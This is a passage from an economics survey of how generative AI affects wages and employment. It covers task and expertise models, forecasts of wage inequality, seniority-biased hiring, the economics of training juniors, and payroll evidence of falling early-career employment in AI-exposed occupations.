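Workers are better off if they learn from the tool, because they can take what they learn to another employer. When the support assistant broke down, agents who had used it for some months still handled chats faster than before they had it. These estimates are noisy, though, and the improvement appeared only among agents who had followed its suggestions closely. In the Argentine trial, participants also answered questions about the problem after losing access to AI. Less-educated participants who had used it scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than less-educated participants who had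 not, much less than the 1.24 they gained while they had the assistant.

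## How removing tasks changes the expertise a job requires

An AI tool can make workers more productive and still lower their pay if it lets many more people do the job. The task model does not directly capture this effect because it measures how many tasks a group of workers loses. Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that it also matters which tasks are automated. If machines take over the easy parts of a job, fewer people qualify for what remains, so pay rises and employment falls. If machines take over the hard parts, more people qualify, so pay falls and employment rises. Some forecasts of AI's effect on wages across the economy now use a similar idea.

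### Easy tasks and hard tasks

In this model, expertise is the ability to do a task that most people cannot do without training. It earns extra pay and keeps people who lack it out of the occupation. Autor and Thompson use the term "generic" for tasks that need no training, such as greeting customers.

They assume that anyone who can do a hard task can also do easier ones, and that tasks come in bundles, so each person in an occupation has to do every task that machines do not. For example, a consultant files travel receipts, although a clerk would do it for less, because only the consultant knows what each expense was for. In the older task model, the firm could give the receipts to whoever handled them most cheaply.

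As automation improves, it can raise an occupation's pay for years and then make it collapse. Suppose an auditor's job consists of five tasks of rising difficulty, plus some generic work such as arranging meetings. Software automates the five tasks one by one, starting with the easiest. Once it has automated four, the auditor does only the hardest task and the generic work, completes more audits and earns more, and the job still requires an auditor's training. When software automates the fifth task too, only the generic work remains, which anyone can do. Newcomers enter, and in the model pay drops at once to the level of unskilled work.

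### How to score a task

To test this, Autor and Thompson used vocabulary to measure the expertise in each task. Specialists invent words for things they discuss often, while everyone else gets by with common ones. Expert words are therefore rare in ordinary reading and usually come from one field. "Elasticity" fits because it is used mostly in economics. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it doesn't fit because it could appear in almost any subject.

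The word scores come from a guide to 140,000 words in American school and college texts. On its scale, a word that scores 10 points lower is ten times as rare, so "luminance" (30.5) is about a thousand times as rare as "color" (61.0). Autor and Thompson reverse the scale so that rarer words score higher, average the scores of the words in each task description, and then average the task scores in each occupation. They express the result in standard deviations across occupations in 1980.

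The scores track pay reasonably well. An occupation one standard deviation above another in expertise paid about 16 log points more in 1980 and 31 more in 2018, and the link is weaker but still clear among occupations whose workers have similar schooling. Some individual scores are odd. Dental assistants, for example, score higher than computer scientists, who earn more than twice as much. Managers have the highest average score of any broad group of occupations, but within that group the higher-scoring occupations pay less, apparently because descriptions of executives' tasks use vague phrases such as "improve efficiency", which get low scores. This is a drawback when applying the method to senior office work.

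To measure how tasks changed over time, Autor and Thompson compared the task descriptions in the 1977 *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* with those in O\*NET in 2018. The two databases rarely describe a task in the same words, so the researchers used software that converts each sentence into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to sentences with similar meanings. A 1977 task with no close match in the same occupation in 2018 counts as removed, and a 2018 task with no match in 1977 counts as added. File clerks, for example, lost the task of punching data onto cards and gained the task of entering data into computer systems, though this is arguably the same task with a new machine.

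### Two kinds of clerk

Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did a lot of routine work in 1980, and computers took over much of it. Accounting clerks lost mostly basic bookkeeping, the easier part of their job, and kept the problems that need training to solve. Inventory clerks lost the harder part of their job, such as computing prices and checking stock against specifications, and kept counting, stocking and weighing.

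| | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Hourly pay in 1980 | Hourly pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Accounting clerks' real pay rose 39 percent, compared with roughly a quarter for all workers, while their number fell by almost a third. Inventory clerks' real pay fell 13 percent, and their number nearly tripled. A measure of how many tasks computers could do would have put both occupations in the same category.

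Evidence from two occupations is not enough to settle the question, because other changes also affected them. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks might have fallen because firms need a limited amount of bookkeeping, regardless of who is qualified to do it. The growth of warehouses and online shopping probably also created jobs for inventory clerks.

### What happened across 303 occupations

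Autor and Thompson therefore looked at 303 occupations that cover American civilian employment. Among occupations with the same change in the number of tasks, a rise of one standard deviation in expertise went with about 18 percent higher pay between 1980 and 2018, and a rise of a tenth of a standard deviation went with about 5 percent fewer jobs. A 10 percent increase in the number of tasks went with about 3 percent higher pay and 14 percent more jobs, which fits the task model's prediction that more tasks raise both.

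These relationships are statistically solid but explain little of the difference in pay growth between occupations. Changes in expertise alone account for under 4 percent of it, and changes in the number of tasks for about 8 percent. Shifts were also usually far smaller than a whole standard deviation. Clerical jobs, the group whose expertise rose most, gained about 0.12 standard deviations over the period.

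The method is most useful for explaining why pay in routine occupations has not consistently fallen, even though employment in them has shrunk for decades. Autor and Thompson used a language model to sort the 1977 tasks into routine and other work, then calculated how the expertise each occupation required would change if every routine task disappeared. Pay fell relative to other occupations where the routine tasks had required more expertise than the rest of the job, and rose where they had required less. The prediction uses only descriptions from 1977, so later changes in the jobs cannot have affected it. This makes it better evidence about whether losing routine tasks caused the changes in pay.

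The sizes of the estimates do not fit together so well. A predicted gain of one standard deviation produced an actual gain of only about 0.04, yet it went with about 5 percent higher pay, roughly eight times the pay response that the direct estimate implies. Either the measure of actual change is very noisy, or routine work also affected pay in some other way.

The evidence on employment in this test is weaker still. The predicted fall in employment appears only when Autor and Thompson leave out four occupations that shrank dramatically: telephone operators and three kinds of machine operator. They leave these out because their model assumes that some generic work always remains for people to do. But with AI, that assumption may fail for more occupations, as it did for telephone operators.

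### Support agents, translators and accounting clerks

Autor and Thompson's data stop in 2018, so these applications to AI are reasoning from their model and not findings.

Companies can use AI in customer support in two ways. A chatbot can handle easy requests, such as password resets, and pass the difficult ones to people. Or an assistant, like the tool that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, can suggest the answer to a technical problem while the agent keeps the customer calm. Suppose an agent's job consists of ten equal tasks, five easy (one standard deviation below the average for the job) and five hard (one above). Either kind of AI takes over two tasks completely. The table applies Autor and Thompson's estimates and shows the results in log points, relative to other occupations.

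| | Two easy tasks go | Two hard tasks go |
|---|---|---|
| Change in average expertise, in standard deviations | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Effect on pay through expertise | +4.4 | −4.4 |
| Effect on pay of having fewer tasks | −6.7 | −6.7 |
| **Total change in pay** | **−2.3** | **−11.1** |
| Effect on employment through expertise | −12.8 | +12.8 |
| Effect on employment of having fewer tasks | −28.6 | −28.6 |
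| **Total change in employment** | **−41.4** | **−15.8** |

Both companies would have the same exposure score. Agents who lose the easy tasks keep most of their pay, but far fewer of them keep their jobs. Their pay falls slightly because the finding that losing easy tasks raises pay applies when the total number of tasks stays the same, and these agents have fewer. If the company also gave its agents two new hard tasks, the estimates imply that pay would rise by 7 log points and employment would fall by about 20 log points.

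For translators, the effect of automation depends on what the client will accept. A court needs a translation that someone can vouch for, and finding a wrong clause in a fluent text takes at least as much knowledge of both languages as translating it. The few translators who do this work could earn more. A company that publishes product manuals may accept the machine's version as it is, which leaves only file formatting, a task that doesn't require a translator's expertise.

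Accounting clerks gained after 1980 because software left them the discrepancies that took judgement to resolve. A language model can now read the invoice, the bank statement and the emails about a disputed payment, and suggest what went wrong. If clients and auditors come to trust its answer, the clerks will lose the task that kept other people out of the occupation. The economic model then predicts a sudden fall in their pay, as it does for the auditor who loses the fifth task.

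### A forecast in which AI narrows the wage gap

When many occupations change at once, workers move between them and prices adjust. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, use a general-equilibrium model that accounts for these changes together to forecast how AI will change American wages.

Workers in their model have five kinds of skill: manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal. They choose among 93 occupations and learn by doing tasks that are somewhat too hard for them. AI can speed up everyone who does a task, take the task over, or simplify it so that it requires less skill.

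Simplification raises the productivity of underqualified workers by reducing the gap between their skill and what a task requires. The productivity lost to this gap grows with its square. On a skill scale from 1 to 7, a worker one level short is about 4 percent less productive at the task, and a worker two levels short is about 16 percent less productive. If drafting a report requires a verbal skill of 5 and a clerk has a 3, AI that lowers the requirement to 4 raises the clerk's output on that task by about 14 percent. An analyst with a skill of 5 gains nothing and now faces competition from the clerk.

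Althoff and Reichardt estimated the penalty from a survey that has followed a group of Americans since 1979, recording their test scores, occupations and pay. They had language models rate the skills that each of 19,530 O\*NET tasks requires, with and without AI. For a sample of economists' tasks, the ratings without AI had a correlation of 0.70 with the average of two human experts' ratings. The models also estimated how much time AI would save on each task and whether it could do at least 90 percent of the task alone.

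In scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, AI can take over about 14, 22 and 37 percent of tasks, respectively. Wage inequality, measured by the 90–10 ratio (pay at the 90th percentile divided by pay at the 10th), falls by 13, 24 and 33 percent. In the moderate scenario, average wages rise by 28 percent, with the largest gains for the lowest-paid workers and almost none for the top 1 percent.

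Nearly all of the narrowing in inequality comes from simplification, and without it inequality would rise slightly. Wages grow because of the other two channels. In the moderate scenario, speeding workers up would alone raise average wages by 22 percent, and automation alone would raise them by 8 percent. Simplification alone would lower them by about 3 percent, because workers learn less from easier tasks. The average worker's verbal skill falls from 3.58 to 3.34.

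Engineers and scientists are forecast to become more numerous while their relative pay falls, which resembles the pattern that Autor and Thompson found in the past. But Althoff and Reichardt find that AI's removal of tasks contributes little to this. In their ratings, the tasks that AI takes over are usually not much easier or harder than the rest of the job, so removing them barely changes who qualifies. Simplification, by contrast, lowers the requirements of the tasks that people keep.

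### A smaller effect from a different mechanism

Carpena and Galle (2026), in *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change*, also forecast some narrowing, though in their model AI does not simplify jobs. They divide American workers into 270 groups by sex, education, age and region, and jobs into nine broad occupations. In each occupation, workers and machines produce output together, and AI makes the machines more productive.

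Three elasticities decide who gains. Call the elasticity of substitution between workers and machines m, the elasticity of demand for an occupation's output d, and the elasticity with which workers move between occupations r. In the simplest version of the model,

Percentage change in relative pay = (m − d) / (r + m − 1) × percentage change in relative cost

When AI makes one occupation's output cheaper than another's, the effect on its workers' relative pay depends on how readily employers replace workers with machines (m), how much more customers buy when the price falls (d), and how easily workers move between occupations (r). If the output becomes 10 percent cheaper, and m is 1.95, d is 1.34 and r is 2.9, relative pay falls by about 1.6 percent, because employers replace workers faster than customers buy more of the output. If d were larger than m, relative pay would rise. The easier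 it is for workers to move, the smaller the change, because those who leave spread the loss to other occupations.

Carpena and Galle forecast that real wages will rise in every occupation. Administrative workers and scientific technicians gain least, because AI affects much of their work and substitutes for them fairly easily. They expect total real income to grow by 8.7 percent, with about half of that coming from longer hours and more people working. The pay gap between more and less educated workers narrows modestly, and people who did not finish high school gain most.

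The two forecasts agree on direction for different reasons. In Carpena and Galle's model, educated workers do slightly worse because more of them work in exposed occupations, much as in the task model when machines take over graduates' tasks. In Althoff and Reichardt's model, differences in exposure between occupations have little effect on pay, and the gap closes because less skilled people become better at the same tasks and can enter occupations that were out of reach. Carpena and Galle's result is more cautious, but their nine occupations are too broad to show the effect Althoff and Reichardt describe, since all "professionals" form one occupation.

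### What the forecasts assume

In Althoff and Reichardt's model, switching occupation costs a worker the equivalent of a 29 percent wage loss, though new entrants choose their first job without paying it. The cost is the same whether a waiter becomes a cook or a lawyer, and the model leaves out degree requirements, licensing and employers who only interview people with the usual credentials. If those barriers remain while AI simplifies legal work, existing lawyers benefit and the clerks who could now do the work do not. The model also rules out unemployment caused by AI, because wages adjust until everyone has a job.

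Carpena and Galle allow for unemployment in their fuller version. They use changes in the workforce between 2000 and 2007 to estimate how easily people move, and find that older workers move less readily than younger ones. The estimates are imprecise, and workers may find it harder to escape a technology that affects most office occupations at once.

The bigger question is how long a task stays simplified before AI takes it over. The clerk in the example gains when AI lowers the requirement from 5 to 4. If it falls to 1, anyone can do the task, and the firm may soon stop paying a person to do it. Althoff and Reichardt partly allow for this. Inequality still falls in their rapid scenario, where AI automates far more tasks, but it falls because the tasks people keep become even easier and displaced workers always find other work. They compare simplification to the "non-autonomous AI" in a model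 by the economists Ide and Talamàs, which helps less skilled workers solve hard problems. Autor and Thompson note that such models can also produce the opposite result, with AI raising the pay of the most knowledgeable workers and lowering everyone else's.

Some evidence suggests that simplification has begun. Althoff and Reichardt applied a version of the vocabulary measure to job advertisements and found that, after 2022, expert language declined in the occupations they expected AI to simplify most. By early 2026 the gap had reached 0.4 standard deviations for each standard deviation of predicted simplification. The timing is consistent with AI simplifying these jobs, but employers also began using AI to write advertisements in those years, which could change the wording without changing the work.

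Adoption costs matter more for average pay than for inequality. Less educated workers use AI less, so Althoff and Reichardt ran a version of their model in which adopting it costs a firm between 22 and 28 percent of a worker's output, with the highest cost for the slowest learners. They derived these figures from surveys of AI use in 2024. The 90–10 ratio still falls by 15 percent in the moderate scenario, but the gain in average wages shrinks from 28 percent to 0.3 percent. Costs should fall as the tools become easier to use, so the true wage gain probably lies within that very wide range.

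The Althoff and Reichardt forecast covers wages only. If the owners of AI systems and other capital gain faster than workers do, the gap between rich and poor could widen even while the gap between high and low wages closes.

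## Why junior workers can lose even when AI helps them most

Most experiments found that AI helps novices more than veterans. Yet at American firms that adopted generative AI, junior employment has fallen by about 9 percent relative to other firms, while senior employment has kept growing. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) attribute this to seniority bias in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*: the technology lowers demand for junior workers relative to senior ones within the same firm or occupation. This differs from skill bias because the juniors and seniors may have the same degrees. Experiments that keep everyone on the same tasks cannot detect this change in demand.

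### Who does which task

The May 2026 revision of Hosseini and Lichtinger's paper contains a task model with juniors and seniors in place of graduates and non-graduates. The model ranks a firm's tasks from simplest to most complex. At an accounting firm, the simplest task might be copying figures out of invoices and the most complex might be telling a client that the books are wrong, with reconciling accounts and drafting reports in between.

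Seniors may be better at every task, but their advantage grows with complexity. Each task still goes to whoever can do it at the lowest cost, so juniors do the tasks below a certain level of complexity and seniors do those above it.

AI then takes over the simplest tasks, all of which juniors used to do, because it does them more cheaply. It also makes people faster at the tasks they keep. Based on the experiments, Hosseini and Lichtinger assume that juniors speed up at least as much as seniors. They hold wages and the firm's output fixed, so only the number of juniors and seniors the firm needs can change.

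Juniors lose some tasks to AI, and this displacement effect always lowers demand for them. The reallocation effect works in their favour. If AI speeds juniors up more than seniors, some tasks just above the boundary between junior and senior work become cheaper for juniors to do, and the firm moves those tasks down to them.

The labour-per-task effect is the change in the hours needed for each task that people keep. (Hosseini and Lichtinger call it the productivity effect.) A faster junior needs less time for each report, but reports also become cheaper, so the firm may want more of them. The balance depends on λ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks:

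Hours per task after AI ÷ hours before = (unit cost after ÷ unit cost before)^λ × (1 + g)^(λ−1)

Here g is the gain in speed, and unit cost is the cost of producing one unit of the firm's output. When λ is one, the second term is zero. The firm uses just enough extra reports to offset the time saved on each, and hours fall only because the whole product costs less to make.

When λ is below one, the firm needs a nearly fixed mix of tasks and has little use for extra reports, so the more AI helps juniors, the fewer of them it needs. Suppose λ is 0.5 and unit cost falls by 5 percent. If AI makes juniors 5 percent faster, hours per task fall by about 5 percent. If it makes them 36 percent faster, the gain for the weakest support agents in the customer service study, hours fall by about 16 percent.

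When λ is above one, juniors' hours per task can rise instead. At λ = 2 and with the same fall in unit cost, they rise if AI makes juniors at least 11 percent faster.

### A worked example

Suppose juniors and seniors each do half of a firm's tasks, every task has equal weight, λ is one and wages do not change. AI takes over 10 percent of all tasks, all of them junior, and does them 20 percent more cheaply. It also makes juniors 5 percent faster and seniors 2 percent faster, so unit cost falls by 5 percent. Suppose too that the boundary moves from 0.50 to 0.52, so juniors gain 2 percent of all tasks from seniors.

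Juniors now do 42 percent of the tasks instead of 50, and seniors do 48 percent. Each task takes 5 percent less labour, whichever group does it. The table shows the change in the labour the firm needs from each group, as a percentage of that group's original level.

| | Juniors | Seniors |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement effect | −20.0 | 0 |
| Labour-per-task effect | −4.0 | −4.8 |
| Reallocation effect | +3.8 | −4.0 |
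| **Total, output unchanged** | **−20.2** | **−8.8** |
| **Total, output up 10 percent** | **−12.2** | **+0.3** |

Juniors gained more speed than seniors and took over some of their tasks, but if output stays the same, the firm needs a fifth less junior labour and also less senior labour. If the firm uses its lower costs to win 10 percent more work, it needs as many seniors as before and about 12 percent fewer juniors. Output would have to grow by about 25 percent for the firm to need as many juniors as before, and it would then need 14 percent more seniors.

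Hosseini and Lichtinger leave this growth out of the formal model but note that it could explain why senior employment has held up. Some evidence suggests that this growth matters. A policy brief from SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, reports that employment grew by 10 percent in the two years after firms adopted enterprise AI. But firms that were already expanding may have been quicker to buy AI, so AI did not necessarily cause the growth.

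### When juniors lose more than seniors

In this model, juniors fare worse relative to seniors when AI takes over many tasks. They fare better when AI speeds them up much more than it speeds up seniors, or when the seniors' advantage rises only slightly near the boundary.

In the worked example, juniors lose more than seniors if the boundary moves by less than five percentage points, half the share of tasks that AI took over. At exactly five points, each group ends up with 45 percent of the tasks. The example assumes that the seniors' advantage rises by about 1.5 percent with each percentage point up the list of tasks, so the boundary moves by only two points.

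The result would change if gains were as unequal as those in the customer service study. If AI made juniors 36 percent faster and seniors no faster, the boundary would move by about 21 points at the same slope, and juniors would come out ahead. The move would stay below five points only if the seniors' advantage rose about four times as steeply. That is possible where rules or trust limit what juniors may do, as when an analyst who drafts twice as fast still cannot sign an audit.

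The model also assumes that every automated task was junior work. Hosseini and Lichtinger argue that juniors still bear more of the displacement if AI takes some senior tasks, as long as most automated tasks are junior ones.

### What job advertisements show

Hosseini and Lichtinger looked for displacement and reallocation in 355,013 job ads from 1,000 firms. They used a language model to list the O\*NET tasks each ad required. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had ever advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. They then compared how common each task was before and after ChatGPT's release.

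Tasks exposed to AI became less common in junior job advertisements at firms that adopted it. Each standard deviation of exposure lowered the growth in a task's share of junior advertisements by about 4 percentage points, compared with firms that had not adopted AI. The difference between the least and most exposed tasks was 15 to 17 points. Senior advertisements showed no such decline. The evidence is suggestive, since the estimate for juniors is significant only at the 10 percent level. The difference between juniors and seniors is significant at the 5 percent level in one version of the test and at the 10 percent level in the other.

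Hosseini and Lichtinger found no sign of reallocation, since tasks that had mostly appeared in senior advertisements before 2023 did not become more common in junior ones. But the margin of error is wide enough to include a shift about as large as the displacement they found. The test also covers senior tasks in general, while in the model only those just above the boundary move. And advertisements show what firms want from new recruits, so they could miss a partner handing harder work to an analyst who already has the job.

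Hosseini and Lichtinger rely on the experiments for the labour-per-task effect. The experiments show that juniors get faster, but not that firms then use fewer of them. Whether firms do so depends on λ.

Data on the use of Claude give some support to the assumption that AI mainly takes over junior tasks. Automation averaged 52 percent of classified use in occupations staffed mostly by juniors and 40 percent in those staffed mostly by seniors. However, this compares different occupations, such as secretaries and managers, rather than juniors and seniors in the same occupation.

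Managers also say they are less likely to use AI instead of hiring a junior when the work needs judgement. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine a lasting need for extra entry-level work. A random half read about standardised tasks, such as maintaining data, and the rest read about tasks that need judgement, such as preparing individual recommendations. Managers then rated, from one to five, how likely they were to use AI instead of hiring someone. The average was 3.2 for standardised work and about half a point lower for work needing judgement. These are stated intentions, but they suggest that firms' willingness to hire juniors depends on the tasks as well as on juniors' lack of experience.

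### Codified and tacit knowledge

One explanation for why AI might replace beginners and help veterans is that the two groups know different things. Codified knowledge is what people can write down and teach, such as the rules for valuing a building. Tacit knowledge comes only from practice, such as the sense that a client's explanation does not add up. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge, and language models can supply much of it because they learn from written text. A veteran can use the same model to look up the rules and then judge whether the answer makes sense.

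Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for this pattern in payroll records covering millions of American workers. They had a language model score 7,514 job titles from 1 to 10 on how much each job relies on codified knowledge and, separately, on tacit knowledge. They then averaged the scores for each occupation and classed it as high or low on each kind of knowledge, so an occupation could be high on both.

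Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge. Employment of older workers grew faster in occupations that rely heavily on tacit knowledge, and both results fit the theory.

The codified result is no longer statistically significant once the researchers control for the share of an occupation's workers who have college degrees, but the tacit result for experienced workers remains significant. College teaches codified knowledge, so the control may remove part of the effect the researchers want to measure. But something unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may also have hurt young people in graduate occupations. The payroll data are not enough to distinguish these explanations, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the evidence as purely suggestive.

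It is also doubtful that tacit knowledge is safe from AI. The AI assistant in the customer service study passed some of the best agents' methods on to novices, though no one had written them down. A firm that records how its veterans work may be producing training data for a system that competes with them. The scores do not reflect this because the language model was instructed to treat customer service as tacit knowledge.

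### When routine work pays for training

An analyst at an accounting firm drafts reports while learning to become a partner. Hosseini and Lichtinger model only the report drafting, but they acknowledge that AI may also disrupt how firms pay for training.

The economist Gary Becker argued that firms won't pay for general training, because a rival can hire the worker afterwards. Luis Garicano's Silicon Continent essay *The AI Becker problem* describes how firms usually get round this by giving juniors work that earns money while they learn. A law firm can bill a first-year associate at $400 to $600 an hour for reviewing contracts. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm loses the income that paid for the training.

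Garicano and Rayo model this bargain in *Training in the Age of AI*. Trainees have no money to pay for their training and can't credibly promise to pay later, so they pay by working for less than the value of what they produce. Rayo told Kellogg Insight for *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) that "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing." But AI can also make fully trained people more productive, so the firm has more to teach and profits more from advanced trainees.

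The outcome depends on how much more a fully trained worker produces than a novice who knows just enough to do better than AI alone. If the trained worker produces more than e (about 2.72) times as much, training a junior is at least as profitable as before AI. Below that ratio, firms shorten the training because they have less knowledge to sell to juniors, and further advances in AI could end it altogether.

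A simplified version of the problem shows where e comes from. Suppose a trainee can leave at any time and earn as much as they can then produce. The firm keeps what the trainee produces during training and teaches just fast enough to make staying worthwhile. Longer training gives the firm more years of cheap work, but the trainee starts out knowing less, so the early years are worth less. In today's money, the firm's profit is

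T × Y × e^(−rT)

where T is the length of training in years, Y is a trained worker's yearly output and r is the interest rate. Profit is highest when T is 1/r, and the trainee then starts out producing Y/e, or 37 percent of a trained worker's output. If AI alone can produce more than that, the firm has no use for such a beginner. It must start the trainee at a higher level, which leaves less to teach and fewer years of cheap work.

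The next table applies this to a law firm, with invented figures and an interest rate of 10 percent.

| Trained lawyer's yearly output | Yearly output of AI alone | Ratio | Years of training | Firm's profit before teaching costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | None | – | 10 | $1.47 million |
| $400,000 | $200,000 | 2.0 | 6.9 | $1.39 million |
| $400,000 | $300,000 | 1.3 | 2.9 | $0.86 million |
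| $600,000 | $200,000 | 3.0 | 10 | $2.21 million |

If teaching one junior takes $1 million of partners' time, the firm stops hiring juniors in the third case, even though a trained lawyer still produces more than AI. In the fourth case, AI has made trained lawyers so much more productive that training is more profitable than before. The second case shows that a ratio below e does not end training by itself.

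*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models novices who accept low pay for routine work because it lets them watch experts and pick up tacit knowledge. Each firm that automates this work saves money now, but the next generation of experts learns less. In the model, firms automate more entry-level work than would be best for society.

Ide estimates that automating 5 percent of entry-level work would lower long-run growth in American output per person by about 0.05 percentage points a year, and automating 30 percent by about 0.35 points. Ide assumes that 65 percent of growth comes from passing on tacit knowledge, leaves out any help AI gives to innovation, and presents the figures as an illustration, not a forecast. The loss would be smaller if some routine tasks teach novices nothing.

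An AI assistant that gives expert advice could make up for part of the lost learning. This idea builds on Ide's earlier work with Talamàs, in which AI can hold knowledge that nobody has written down. But novices who expect to have such an assistant later have less reason to accept years of low pay to learn, so fewer of them would want training and fewer firms would offer it.

### Cutting hiring before the work is automated

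Junior employment at adopting firms began to fall in early 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release. Firms usually take years to automate work, but Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that some stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon.

Employing fewer juniors before AI takes over any of their work can make sense if dismissing people is expensive. Suppose a junior costs $60,000 a year in pay and $6,000 to recruit, and dismissing one costs $20,000. A firm that expects to dismiss its most recent recruit next year should add that cost today, discounted to about $19,000, which raises the cost of a junior from $66,000 to $85,000. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's formula, if doubling the staff raises output by about 41 percent, the firm then employs about 40 percent fewer juniors this year.

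Several facts fit this account. Mentions of AI on companies' investor calls tripled between late 2022 and the second quarter of 2023. Junior employment fell because hiring slowed, not because more people left. Hosseini and Lichtinger also cite a 2023 news report that IBM would pause hiring because it planned to replace 7,800 jobs with AI. *You’re (not) Hired*, a 2026 working paper from the US Census Bureau, finds that hiring of workers aged 22 to 24 fell immediately after ChatGPT's release in the industries and states most exposed to AI. But other causes that began at the same time could also explain an immediate fall.

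However, Hosseini and Lichtinger also find that junior employment at firms advertising for someone to integrate AI follows the same path as at other firms until about two quarters after the first advertisement. Firms acting on expectations alone should have cut hiring earlier. The advertisement is only a rough guide to when a firm starts using AI, though, because it can come long afterward.

### Telling the explanations apart

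All of these mechanisms reduce junior employment, so a fall alone cannot show which one is responsible. They differ in where and when the fall should happen.

If displacement is the main cause, firms should hire fewer juniors for the tasks AI can do and about as many as before for the rest. The survey by Rost and Stephany fits this pattern, since managers were less willing to replace juniors who do complex work. If the labour-per-task effect is the main cause, hiring should fall even where AI has taken over no tasks, because each junior gets through more work. Companies could test this by giving an AI assistant to randomly chosen branches and tracking hiring at every branch.

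The training problem should also reduce the hiring of juniors for work that AI cannot do, because their routine work no longer covers the cost of teaching them the rest of the job. Hiring should fall most where training takes years and is useful to rival firms, as in law, and less where trainees can agree to stay for a fixed period or repay the cost. Firms are likely to keep hiring people who are already trained.

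If firms are hiring less in anticipation of AI, hiring should fall before they use it much, and most sharply in countries where dismissing workers is expensive. In the German survey, about 31 percent of managers expected AI to reduce their entry-level hiring over the next two years, and 63 percent expected no effect. For experienced staff, 25 percent expected a reduction and only 10 percent an increase, although Rost and Stephany had predicted that AI would raise demand for these workers.

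The explanations also imply different futures for young workers. If firms have overestimated what AI can do, hiring should recover when the automation they expected does not arrive. If routine work no longer pays for training, juniors will stay shut out until employers, governments or trainees find another way to pay for it.

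## Employment of early-career workers since 2022

Payroll records, résumés and job advertisements all show American employers hiring fewer young people for work exposed to AI since late 2022. The largest payroll study finds a 19 percent shortfall in early-career employment, and a study of individual firms finds about 9 percent fewer juniors at those that adopted generative AI. The two figures come from different comparisons, and both could hold even if white-collar employment grew overall.

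### The 19 percent shortfall

ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, runs payroll for firms that employ more than 26 million people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues follow firms that appear in ADP's records every month from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. Following the same firms keeps ADP's gains and losses of clients from looking like changes in employment, but it leaves out firms that opened or closed during the period. The firms in the sample have also grown faster than American employers in general.

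The researchers ranked occupations by exposure to AI (β), using GPT-4's ratings from 2023, and divided them into fifths. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the two most exposed fifths employed about 57 percent of the workers aged 22 to 25. By June 2026, employment of that age group had fallen by about 11 percent in those occupations and grown by about 10 percent in the other three fifths.

Early-career employment in the exposed occupations has fallen 11 percent since 2022. If these occupations had grown as fast as the others, it would have risen 10 percent. It is therefore 19 percent below where it would have been (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81).

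For every 1,000 young workers in AI-exposed occupations in 2022, there are now 890. If their employment had grown as fast as in other occupations, there would be 1,100. Of the 210 missing jobs, 110 are a decline since 2022 and 100 are growth that did not happen. Counting those 100 assumes that exposed occupations would otherwise have grown like the rest, and the dispute over AI's role is mainly about whether that assumption is fair.

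Brynjolfsson and colleagues' headline figure rose from 13 percent in the first version of their study to 16 percent in November 2025 and later to 19 percent, partly because the method changed. The first two figures came from a regression that compared jobs within the same firm, so a firm that cut every kind of job equally did not add to the gap. The 19 percent figure compares total headcounts.

| Data up to | Shortfall after adjusting for changes at each firm | Shortfall in total headcounts |
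|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 13% | 15% |
| September 2025 | 16% | – |
| June 2026 | – | 19% |

On a consistent measure, the gap widened by four percentage points, not six, in eleven months. The researchers now prefer the simpler figure because it requires no modelling choices. Their within-firm estimates still point to a decline, but the size and precision vary with the sample and how the team processes the data. The direction of the result is therefore more reliable than any exact percentage.

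### Which young workers

The shortfall shrinks quickly with age. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared employment growth in the exposed occupations with growth in the least exposed fifth for each age group. The table gives the differences in percentage points from November 2022 to June 2026, for firms in the data since 2018.

| Age | Second most exposed fifth | Most exposed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −14.5 | −17.9 |
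| 26–30 | −6.4 | −4.8 |
| 31–34 | −4.5 | −1.4 |
| 35–40 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| 41–49 | +6.5 | +3.1 |
| 50 and over | +1.5 | −0.9 |

In the most exposed fifth, only the estimate for workers aged 22 to 25 is statistically different from zero. In the second most exposed fifth, the decline for workers aged 26 to 30 and the gain for those aged 41 to 49 are also statistically different from zero.

Older workers are a useful comparison because they work in the same occupations. Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations grew by about 10 percent, as seniority-biased technological change predicts. A drop in demand for software alone should have reduced the need for developers of every age. However, payroll records include workers' age but not their seniority, so a 45-year-old in a first programming job counts as an experienced worker.

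The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the payroll figures monthly, shows that the pattern differs between occupations. Among software developers, employment has fallen a lot for those aged 22 to 25, fallen a little for those slightly older, and grown for the rest. The trend is similar for customer service representatives. Age makes little difference among stock clerks, whose work is much less exposed to AI. Among home health aides, employment has grown most for the youngest workers.

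Early-career employment still rose in about 30 percent of the occupations in the most exposed fifth, compared with about 60 percent in the least exposed fifth.

Young women have fared worse than young men. In the most exposed fifth, employment of women aged 22 to 25 has shrunk by 4.5 percent a year since ChatGPT's release, and men's by 2.5 percent. But women also did worse in the least exposed fifth, where their employment grew by 1.3 percent a year and men's by 2.7 percent. The gap between the sexes is therefore only slightly larger in exposed work. Most of the AI-related difference comes from the jobs women hold. In the sample, 44 percent of women work in the most exposed fifth, compared with 32 percent of men.

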